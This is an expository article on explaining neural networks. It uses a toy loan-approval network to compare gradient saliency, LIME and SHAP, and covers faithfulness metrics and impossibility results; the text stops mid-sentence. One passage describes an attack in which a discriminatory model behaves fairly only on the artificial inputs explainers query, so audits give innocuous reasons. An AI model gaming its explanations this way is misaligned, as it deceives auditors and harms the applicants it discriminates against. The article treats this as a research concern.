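# Objective and Concise Explanations of Black-Box Neural Networks

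## Black boxes, explanations and the two demands made of them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers in those steps, adjusting them slightly and repeatedly until the outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. Neural networks now read medical scans, score borrowers and write text. Their outputs come without reasons or, when the network writes text, with reasons that may not be the real ones.

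*Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) traces the effort to supply reasons for neural networks' outputs back to the late 1980s. This work is now called explainable AI or interpretability. A common complaint is that its explanations have no objective measure of quality and are too complicated to use. How fair that is depends on what an explanation is supposed to match, and on what "objective" and "concise" mean.

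### What a network computes

A neural network is built from units. A unit multiplies each input xᵢ by a number wᵢ, called its weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ, called the activation function. The output of a unit with n inputs is φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The simplest φ is a threshold, which outputs 1 if the sum is high enough and 0 otherwise.

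A lender could run such a unit on three facts about an applicant, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has a sufficient income, has savings, and has a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not). Income has weight 2, the other two have weight 1, and the unit approves the loan when 2·income + savings + guarantor ≥ 3. With three yes/no inputs, there are eight possible applicants.

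| Income | Savings | Guarantor | 2·income + savings + guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | approve |

The three approvals are exactly the cases that satisfy the rule "income and (savings or guarantor)". The network has only one unit, the smallest possible size, and anyone can work out its rule from its weights with pencil and paper.

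Larger networks arrange units in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the one before it. The activation function has to be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without the nonlinearity a hundred layers could compute nothing more than one layer can. But the nonlinearity also makes the weights hard to interpret, because how much a weight in an early layer affects the final output depends on which later units respond, and that changes with the input.

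Ras and colleagues write that people call deep networks (those with many layers) black boxes because networks with millions of weights are common and nobody can predict what the interaction of all the parts will produce. The name is a little misleading, because the inner workings are open to inspection. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) stress how odd it is that researchers still do not understand these systems, even though they can read every weight exactly, repeat any run perfectly and alter any part at will, which is more than a physicist or a biologist can hope for. They borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical steps that carry out the algorithm. In neural networks the physical steps are matrix multiplications,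 which researchers understand almost completely, but they do not know the algorithm. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, concedes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of the things they do.

At the extreme, an explanation could be the network's whole calculation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this full chain of functions would explain any prediction but would be of no use to a human. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2019) likewise notes that a complete explanation exists, because the number of operations is finite, but that no one could understand it.

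### Explanations made after training

Some models need no separate explanation. A short decision tree sorts cases by one question after another, so a reader can follow how it reaches each output. Networks that were not built to be readable have to be explained afterwards, and the literature calls these explanations post-hoc. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, list the usual methods. Among these, SHAP and LIME give each input feature a number for its share in one output (a feature attribution). Saliency maps mark the pixels that mattered in an image. Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have to change for the output to change. Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics now use these methods routinely.

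Writers differ on whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, counts as post-hoc explanation. Oh and Jin treat an account of internal workings as another description derived from a finished model. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, place it between post-hoc methods and models that are readable by design. If "post-hoc" means only that an explanation is made after training, for a model that was not built to be explained, the term includes mechanistic interpretability.

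Explanations can also be local, covering one input or a small region around it, or global, covering the whole model. A refused applicant usually wants a local explanation, while an engineer looking for faults often needs a global one. Ras and colleagues judge local explanations to be more faithful, as one would expect, since a simple description can fit a model more easily in one neighbourhood than everywhere. However, a local explanation may not apply to the next applicant.

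An explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model is wrong. If a lender's network refuses people because of their postcode, a faithful explanation of the refusal mentions the postcode, whether or not postcodes have anything to do with repayment. Oh and Jin argue that a model can predict a phenomenon very well without working the way the phenomenon works, so even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model describes only the model. At best it supplies a hypothesis about the world, which then needs evidence from elsewhere.

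### The same outputs or the same steps

One might want to know which outputs a network gives and what internal steps produce them. An explanation can be right about the outputs but wrong about the steps.

Anthropic's researchers found a clean case in Claude. They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. Asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. The researchers then traced the internal computation that had produced the answer and found two paths running in parallel. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, somewhere near 92, while the other worked out precisely that the last digit had to be 5. Put together, these give 95. The schoolbook account predicts Claude's answer to this sum, and to every other sum that Claude gets right, but it describes steps that the trace did not show. (Anthropic cautions that its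 method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so the trace is good evidence about the main route and weaker evidence that no carrying happens anywhere.)

The schoolbook account has behavioural faithfulness, meaning that it gives the same outputs as the model. It lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the steps in the explanation to match the steps inside the model. The distinction comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call the mechanistic kind "explanatory faithfulness" and define it layer by layer over a set of inputs D. For each input, the explanation implies intermediate values s₁, s₂ and so on, and the model's successive layers produce values x₁, x₂ and so on. The explanation is faithful in their sense to the extent that each sᵢ is close to the corresponding xᵢ across D. Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness are both matters of degree, and both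 hold only for the inputs in D, so an explanation that fits a lender's network on last year's applicants may fail on a new group.

Matching layer by layer is a slightly awkward requirement. Gauderis and colleagues object that the layers are an arbitrary result of how engineers built the network, since the same computation could use more or fewer layers and some mechanisms span several. They would rather split the model into functional components and require each component's explanation to be detailed enough to reproduce what the component does, within a stated tolerance.

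Even then it can be unclear whether two mechanisms are the same. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 8 + 6 makes 2. Earlier work had found networks that add the numbers as if they were angles on a dial, a procedure known as the Clock. The 2023 paper showed that similar networks often learn a qualitatively different procedure, the Pizza, and that changing a network's width or the strength of its attention (the part that moves information between positions in the input) can switch it abruptly from one to the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined one of the Pizza networks and argued that Clock and Pizza both carry out a single more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its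 remainders under several divisions. Both papers can be right, because an explanation in terms of remainders would match the coarse steps of either network but leave out the finer differences between them. A claim of mechanistic faithfulness therefore means little without a stated level of detail.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation need not describe the model's internal steps, but should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, because this is the main thing users get from explanations. That seems about right for someone deciding whether to reapply for a loan. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which deals with the reasons that language models write for their own answers, takes the opposite view. It argues that tests of outputs alone measure whether the model is consistent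 with itself, and that passing them is always provisional, because the next small change to the input may show that the explanation is unfaithful. This is more of a concern when the stakes are higher or when the model will meet inputs less like those people have tried.

### What "objective" and "concise" can mean

A European ruling about a phone contract includes both demands. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the customer can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a form the customer can understand. Handing over the algorithm alone is not concise and intelligible enough. The court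 suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is information about the system's behaviour. The court did not say how to check that an explanation is true to the system.

Researchers have many measures of explanation quality but have not agreed on which to use. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts the formal definitions of faithfulness into three families: those that penalise an explanation for missing features that matter, those that penalise it for including features that do not, and those that do both. An explanation that names every feature passes the first kind of test but can fail the second, so a score under one definition does not carry over to another. Gauderis and colleagues complain that, without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations of a network's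 mechanisms. Given the formal definitions above, however, it is too strong to say that no objective measure exists.

A score can be called "objective" because it comes out the same whoever computes it, or because it depends on the model and not on how plausible the explanation looks. A large panel that rates explanations for persuasiveness might produce much the same score every time, but it would probably rate the carry-the-one account of 36 + 59 highly. An expert who traces a mechanism by hand is examining the model, but a second expert may grade the result differently. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019), an early attempt at criteria for "objectiveness", included reliance on human judgement among the practices it aimed to replace.

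Even for a score that is objective in both senses, someone has to choose which inputs to use when comparing the explanation with the model, how to measure a mismatch, and how large a mismatch to tolerate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that the measure of precision is also a choice, which depends on what the explanation is for. The most objectivity we can expect is that two people who make the same choices can get the same number.

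The demand for concision arises from the difficulty people have in using explanations. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) observes that most methods return one large, static object for each prediction, such as a heatmap over an entire image, and that people without training find it hard to draw conclusions from it. The paper proposes breaking the prediction into simple components, though it concedes that the simpler the components are, the more of them an explanation may need. It lists parsimony as a separate principle, under which an explanation should leave out less relevant facts wherever that makes it easier to understand and no less faithful to the model.

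The most common way to measure concision is to count the features in an explanation or measure how unevenly the attribution is spread across them. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) reports one proposal that uses the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is high when a few features carry nearly all of the attribution. If the explanation consists of rules, one can count the rules, although a single rule with forty conditions is still long. Gauderis and colleagues instead use description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation in a fixed language. This measure covers features, rules and how they combine, but the result depends on the language chosen. An explanation that takes few bits can also be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand, and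 Ras and colleagues acknowledge that the right degree of simplicity depends partly on the user.

Each demand is trivial to meet alone. The complete list of weights is perfectly faithful, and "a mathematical function" is a short and true description of any component of any network. Gauderis and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum level of faithfulness, then prefer the least complex explanation that reaches it.

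## What feature attributions and other common explanations leave out

Feature attributions are probably the most familiar way to explain a single output of a network. Three standard methods for computing them, gradient saliency, LIME and SHAP, give three different lists for the loan network, and none includes the network's rule.

### Three ways to score the inputs

Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. If S(x) is the network's score for an input x, the explanation is the list of partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ. The brightest pixels on a saliency map are the ones the score is most sensitive to. The loan network's yes/no output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its derivative is uninformative. The sum before the threshold, 2·income + savings + guarantor, has the gradient (2, 1, 1) for every applicant. But this gradient doesn't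 depend on the threshold. It would still be (2, 1, 1) if the lender raised the threshold from 3 to 4, so that only people with all three assets got a loan, or lowered it to 1, so that any single asset was enough.

LIME needs no access to the network's internals. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes how LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. That model's coefficients are the explanation. The loan network has only eight possible inputs, so LIME could use all of them. If all eight are weighted equally, the linear model with the smallest squared error is −1/4 + 3/4·income + 1/4·savings + 1/4·guarantor. It correctly gives 1 to an applicant with all three assets, but it gives 1/2 to an applicant with income alone, whom the network refuses.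 LIME normally gives more weight to copies closer to the original input, which would change the coefficients, but no linear formula reproduces all eight outputs.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the n input features are the players. For a set S of features, v(S) is the network's output when the features in S keep their real values and all the others take a neutral value called the baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is

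φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes when features switch from the baseline to their real values one at a time, in every possible order.

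Take the applicant who has all three assets, with "no" as the baseline. There are six orders.

| Order in which the assets arrive | Asset that turns refusal into approval |
|---|---|
| income, savings, guarantor | savings |
| income, guarantor, savings | guarantor |
| savings, income, guarantor | income |
| savings, guarantor, income | income |
| guarantor, income, savings | income |
| guarantor, savings, income | income |

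Income is decisive in four of the six orders and each of the other two features in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. They add up to 1, the difference between approval (1) and the refusal at the baseline (0). Calculating the values exactly requires the output for every subset of features, which means 8 subsets for three features and about a million for twenty. Software therefore usually estimates them from a sample.

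### The same list from different rules

Suppose another lender scores each applicant as 2/3·income + 1/6·savings + 1/6·guarantor and lends in proportion to the score. The Shapley values for an applicant with all three assets are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because each asset adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the assets are added. But if this applicant's guarantor pulls out, the second lender cuts the loan by a sixth, while the network still approves it in full because the savings are enough. Since the Shapley values are the same for both lenders, the applicant cannot tell from them what losing the guarantor would do to the loan.

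Knowing that the output is only yes or no does not fix this. A lender could approve people whose only asset is income, approve people with all three assets, and refuse everyone else. When income is added first, the applicant is approved, then refused once a second asset is added, and approved again with the third. The averages over all orders are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The list doesn't show that savings and a guarantor can substitute for each other, or that neither counts without income. Such joint effects of several inputs are called interactions. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, study the problem with artificial data whose classes follow AND and OR rules, so that they know which inputs matter. None of the saliency methods they had analysed captured all the information needed for classification in every scenario, and many of them gave irrelevant inputs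 scores above zero. They argue that reducing interactions to one score per input loses important information.

The choice of baseline can make every attribution 0. The network refuses an applicant who has only income. Relative to the all-"no" baseline, every Shapley value for that applicant is 0, because nothing they have changes the refusal. Yet this is the person most likely to want an explanation. With an all-"yes" baseline, the values are 0 for income and −1/2 each for savings and guarantor. Both lists are correct, but the second is more useful. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many disagreements and failures of attribution methods to such choices, including the baseline, what it means for a feature to be "present", and how the method perturbs the input.

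Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that SHAP, LIME and similar methods were never meant to describe the whole behaviour of a system, so leaving parts of it out is not a malfunction.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps barely depended on the network they were supposed to explain. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes in either test, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

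Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when the researchers randomised the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model.

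Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. This method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. The rank correlation between the old and new maps, with plus and minus signs kept, fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. But anyone judging one test image by eye would have missed the change, because the outline of a bird was still visible in its map after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

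*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the data. On custom tasks with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Researchers still run the weight test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check while acknowledging its shortcomings, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applies it to 200 chest X-rays. But an explanation can pass and still leave out important information. The loan network's gradient, (2, 1, 1), would pass because it changes whenever the weights do, yet it doesn't reveal the threshold.

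*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of plausible-looking explanations for random networks from many kinds of method besides saliency maps, including some that examine a network's internal mechanisms. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier used the internal values of an untrained language model with random weights to predict, with some accuracy, whether a film review was positive. The paper recommends a randomised network as a routine control, and describes even that as a low bar.

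### Different methods, different lists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on four datasets covering criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two methods place in the same position.

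For news articles, with k = 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001. The methods generally disagreed more when there were more features, and disagreement was similar or worse for neural networks compared with logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model.

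In a separate survey, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Some chose a method for its theory or because it was more recent, others because the explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflicts, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses showed arbitrary heuristics or no method, represents twelve of these fourteen people.

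Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being miscalculated, because each measures something slightly different. For the loan applicant with all three assets, the weights of income, savings and guarantor are in the ratio 2:1:1 by gradient, 3:1:1 by the simplified LIME and 4:1:1 by SHAP. All three methods rank income first. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, show a worse disagreement, over a network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. The gradient ranks family history first (measured by a score called the diabetes pedigree function), while SHAP ranks glucose first. Body mass index counts against the diagnosis according to SHAP and in favour of it according to LIME. A doctor would have to know a good deal about the methods to reconcile these results.

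One proposed remedy is to train the network so that its explainers agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this and lets the developer control how much they disagree. However, two explainers can agree and both be misleading.

Someone can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. LIME and SHAP query the network on artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person. Rawal and colleagues describe an attack in which a discriminatory model keeps its predictions for real people but handles the artificial inputs without discriminating, so the explanations give innocuous reasons for its predictions.

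Retraining can also change a feature ranking when inputs carry overlapping information. If income and savings nearly always rise together, one network may rely on income and an equally accurate one on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each network must then differ between them, so it cannot also be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once under such conditions. This is a bigger problem for someone who wants an explanation to remain valid after the model is updated than for someone who only wants to understand the current version.

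### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that a feature's attribution score can be useless for inferring whether increasing that feature would help. People often read attributions as advice in this way, for example by assuming that earning more should help if income has a large positive score.

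Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Some models add up a separate function of each feature. An attribution method is linear if, for any such model, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model.

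Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give a score of 0 at the baseline income of zero and 0.5 at an income of 40,000. The first lender's score keeps rising through 40,000, while the second lender's score peaks at 30,000 and is falling at 40,000. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 in both cases, yet a small pay rise would help an applicant earning 40,000 with the first lender and hurt them with the second. The attribution measures the total change in score from the baseline, but the applicant wants to know how the score changes near their current income.

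Bilodeau and colleagues show that the trick works in general. For any local behaviour and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. They then imagine a user who has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, say that more income raises the score or that it lowers it, using only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each taken for the worst model of its kind. The theorem states that

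specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip already reaches equality, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem requires inputs that vary more or less continuously, a baseline away from the input being explained, and a sufficiently flexible class of models. Most neural networks meet these conditions, though the loan network, with its three yes/no inputs, does not. Because the theorem describes a worst case that may never arise in practice, the researchers also tested networks trained on eight real datasets, five tabular and three image. They retrained each network ten times and checked whether attributions could be used to tell which way a feature pushed the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was about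 as good as chance.

Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but the theorem applies only to complete and linear methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which is not complete, reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. They also suggest testing for sensitivity directly by querying the model many times. In an example with ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries reveal over 90% of the time whether a 5% change in the features matters, with no false alarms. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

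### Too much to read

Even a sound attribution can contain more detail than a person can use. A saliency map of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph scores all 50,176 pixels. LIME produces fewer scores by grouping pixels into regions called super-pixels. *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* reproduces an example in which LIME highlights the regions of one picture that led a network to the labels "electric guitar", "acoustic guitar" and "labrador".

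According to the survey, such pictures also need interpreting. A highlighted region shows where the network found something, but not what it found. In another of the survey's examples, a network labels a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant because it relies more on texture than on shape. A heat map covering the cat could look much the same for a network that relied on shape.

Feature attribution methods give each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt a separate score for each token in the answer, so explaining a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt takes 200,000 scores. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) notes that these methods suit tables much better and have to be adapted for language models. The adapted methods can give misleading scores. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), Integrated Gradients gave so much weight to the earliest tokens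 of a text that it obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients returned short lists of tokens for a sentence while other methods returned long ones, and that with some methods the top tokens changed when a different language model was used. The last two papers promote rival methods, so their examples may not be typical.

Very similar inputs can also get different lists. If the loan applicant with all three assets loses the guarantor, the network still approves the loan, but the Shapley values for income, savings and guarantor change from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The share credited to savings triples although the savings are the same. Keeping only the top of the list is also unsafe. For the applicant with all three assets, the top feature is income, but the network refuses people who have income alone.

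### Using a readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks much of this effort is misplaced. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that an explanation that agreed with the black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some inputs, and the user cannot easily tell which ones. For decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, she prefers a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a simple scoring system. She also rejects the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features.

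Krishna and colleagues' accuracy figures support her last point. On the data about criminal defendants, where the task was to predict an existing risk score, logistic regression and a neural network were both 84% accurate. On the loan data, logistic regression reached 74% and the network 70%, although with only 200 test cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The network was no more accurate than logistic regression in either case. The lender in the worked example should simply publish the rule "income and (savings or guarantor)".

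Defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that language and images are different, because nobody has built a readable model that performs as well on them as neural networks do. A single pixel means almost nothing, so even an accurate rule about pixels would be hard to understand, and no short list of rules is enough to produce a conversation. Some researchers are trying to narrow the gap for images. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image network designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and reports that its maps pass the weight-randomisation test. But a map of patches is still much harder to check by hand than a rule.

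## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

Anyone can check a rule about the loan network by going through all eight applicants. Larger networks have far too many possible inputs for that, so researchers test explanations on a sample and summarize the results as a score. Dozens of these scores exist, and most are variations on a few procedures.

### Agreement on a set of inputs

The most direct test treats the explanation as a model in its own right, a surrogate, and counts how often its outputs match the network's. For a network f, a surrogate g and a set of inputs D,

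agreement = (number of x in D for which g(x) = f(x)) / (number of x in D).

Suppose someone explains the loan network with the rule "approve if income". The network refuses all four applicants without income and approves three of the four with income, so the rule matches the network in seven of eight cases. The exception is the applicant who has income but neither savings nor a guarantor, whom the network refuses.

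That figure assumes all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. If no applicant lacks both savings and a guarantor, the mistake never comes up and agreement is 100%. If half of all applicants have income and nothing else, agreement is 50%. All three figures are correct, because faithfulness depends on the set of inputs used to measure it.

A trivial rule can also reach high agreement. "Refuse everyone" matches the loan network in five of eight cases, and it would agree 95% of the time with a lender who turns down 95% of applicants. A surrogate should at least agree with the model more often than the best constant answer does.

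For numerical outputs, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the network's average output. A perfect copy gets 1, and a surrogate that always outputs the average gets 0. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use R² to score SHAP, LIME and similar methods. They turn each explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves, and compare the total with the model's output on inputs that the explanation method has not seen. They fit nothing except a constant, because a flexible model trained on top of the explanation could recover information that the explanation itself lacks. For the loan network, with all eight applicants weighted equally, the best possible sum of separate effects is the linear formula from the simplified LIME. Its R² is 11/15, or about 0.73. The missing 27% is the joint effect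 of the assets, which no sum of separate effects can capture.

It matters that the surrogate sees only the input. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, call an explanation valid if someone could recover the model's output from it with a small average error:

E[ℓ(t(g(x, h(x))), h(x))] ≤ ε₀.

Here h is the model, g produces the explanation, t turns the explanation back into an output, and ℓ measures the error. Because g receives the output h(x) along with the input, the explanation "the network approved this application" is perfectly valid. Wolf and colleagues also prove that, for yes/no outputs, a valid explanation is complete, meaning roughly that no information independent of the explanation can predict the output, so this empty explanation is complete too.

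### Removing the features that are supposed to matter

An attribution or a list of reasons for one decision does not predict outputs for other inputs, at least not directly. Researchers usually test it by masking, that is, replacing some features with a neutral value and running the network again. Let s(x) be the network's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of "approve", and let R be the set of features that the explanation names. Two common scores are

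comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

If the named features matter, removing them should lower the score a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If they are enough, keeping only them should lower the score very little, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name. For the loan applicant who has all three assets, with "no" as the neutral value, some possible explanations score as follows.

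| Features named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| income | 1 | 1 |
| savings | 0 | 1 |
| income, savings | 1 | 0 |
| income, savings, guarantor | 1 | 0 |

"Income" gets the best possible comprehensiveness score and the worst possible sufficiency score, because the network rejects the applicant both without income and with income alone. Neither score penalises an explanation for including all three features when two would be enough.

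Deletion and insertion apply the same idea to a whole ranking. Deletion removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on until nothing is left, while insertion starts from an input in which every feature is neutral and restores the features in order. If Sₖ contains the top k of n features, the averages are

deletion = 1/(n + 1) · Σ s(x without Sₖ),

insertion = 1/(n + 1) · Σ s(x with only Sₖ),

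with k running from 0 to n. A good ranking has low deletion and high insertion. For the applicant with all three assets, the order income, savings, guarantor has a deletion score of 1/4, and the order savings, income, guarantor has 1/2. Both have an insertion score of 1/2, so insertion cannot tell them apart. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts deletion from insertion to get a single number, and proposes explanations that optimise the two areas directly. When a method optimises the score, a good score is no longer independent evidence that its explanations are faithful. The paper does run other checks too, including the weight-randomisation test.

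*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a looser test. It reports the fraction of inputs for which changing the top-ranked feature changes the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one does. A ranking of fifty features could pass with the middle forty-eight in any order.

### Strange inputs and the choice of neutral value

Masking can create inputs that may be unlike any in the network's training data. Suppose a lender trained a network only on people with savings, a guarantor or both. Removing both from an application leaves only income, and the training data didn't determine how the network should treat such applicants. It might reject them while an equally accurate network approves them. When masking changes the output, the cause could be the missing information or just that the input is unusual.

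For photographs, the neutral value could be black, grey, the average colour, a blur or random noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network, using over 2,000 images, then recomputed them with other neutral values. The ranking of the methods changed considerably.

The best explanation under one version of the test may not be the best under another, even for a linear model, whose score is Σ wᵢxᵢ + c. Setting feature i to zero changes the score by wᵢxᵢ, but adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by wᵢ/2 on average. For a model with the score 2a + b and an input with a = 1 and b = 5, zeroing the features makes b more important (a change of 5 against 2), while adding noise makes a more important (1 against 1/2).

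Insertion rankings were more stable, but for the bad reason that any method does well if it quickly restores something resembling a photograph. Insertion begins with a blank image, and on average 80% of the score came from images that were out of distribution for the network. The blank image may not be a neutral starting point either, since the network predicted a class with high confidence for most of the fully masked images.

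Filling the gap with something realistic may put the information back. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator replaces the snow with more snow, the network's output stays the same and the snow appears not to matter. They found that the usual neutral values either removed little information or produced strange images. They instead generate a neutral image that makes the network's last internal layer all zeros. This improves the trade-off but does not remove it, and each network needs its own neutral image.

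Retraining is another way around the problem. In ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", a researcher removes the top-ranked features from all the training and test data, trains a new network on what remains, and computes

drop = accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal and retraining.

The new network was trained on masked inputs, so they no longer differ from its training data, but it is not the network being explained. Suppose the application form also has a payslip box, which is ticked exactly when the applicant has an income, and the original network ignores it. After the researcher removes income, the new network can use the box instead and be just as accurate. Under ROAR, income would then seem hardly to matter, although the original network requires it for every approval. ROAR is better at identifying information that appears only once in the data than at identifying what a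 particular network uses.

### Predicting how the output will change

Infidelity treats the attribution φ as a set of predictions. If I is a change subtracted from the input, the attribution predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

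The choice of which changes to average over can determine which explanation has the lower infidelity. For the applicant with all three assets, the Shapley values are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), while the list (1, 0, 0) attributes the approval entirely to income. If the test removes one asset at a time, only removing income turns the approval into a refusal. The list (1, 0, 0) predicts this and has an infidelity of 0, against 1/18 for the Shapley values. If the test removes every possible combination of assets with equal probability, (1, 0, 0) wrongly predicts that losing both savings and guarantor makes no difference. Its infidelity rises to 1/7, above the Shapley values' 2/21.

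Sensitivity scores usually accompany infidelity, but they measure robustness, as *XAI-Units* (2025) notes. The common version is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

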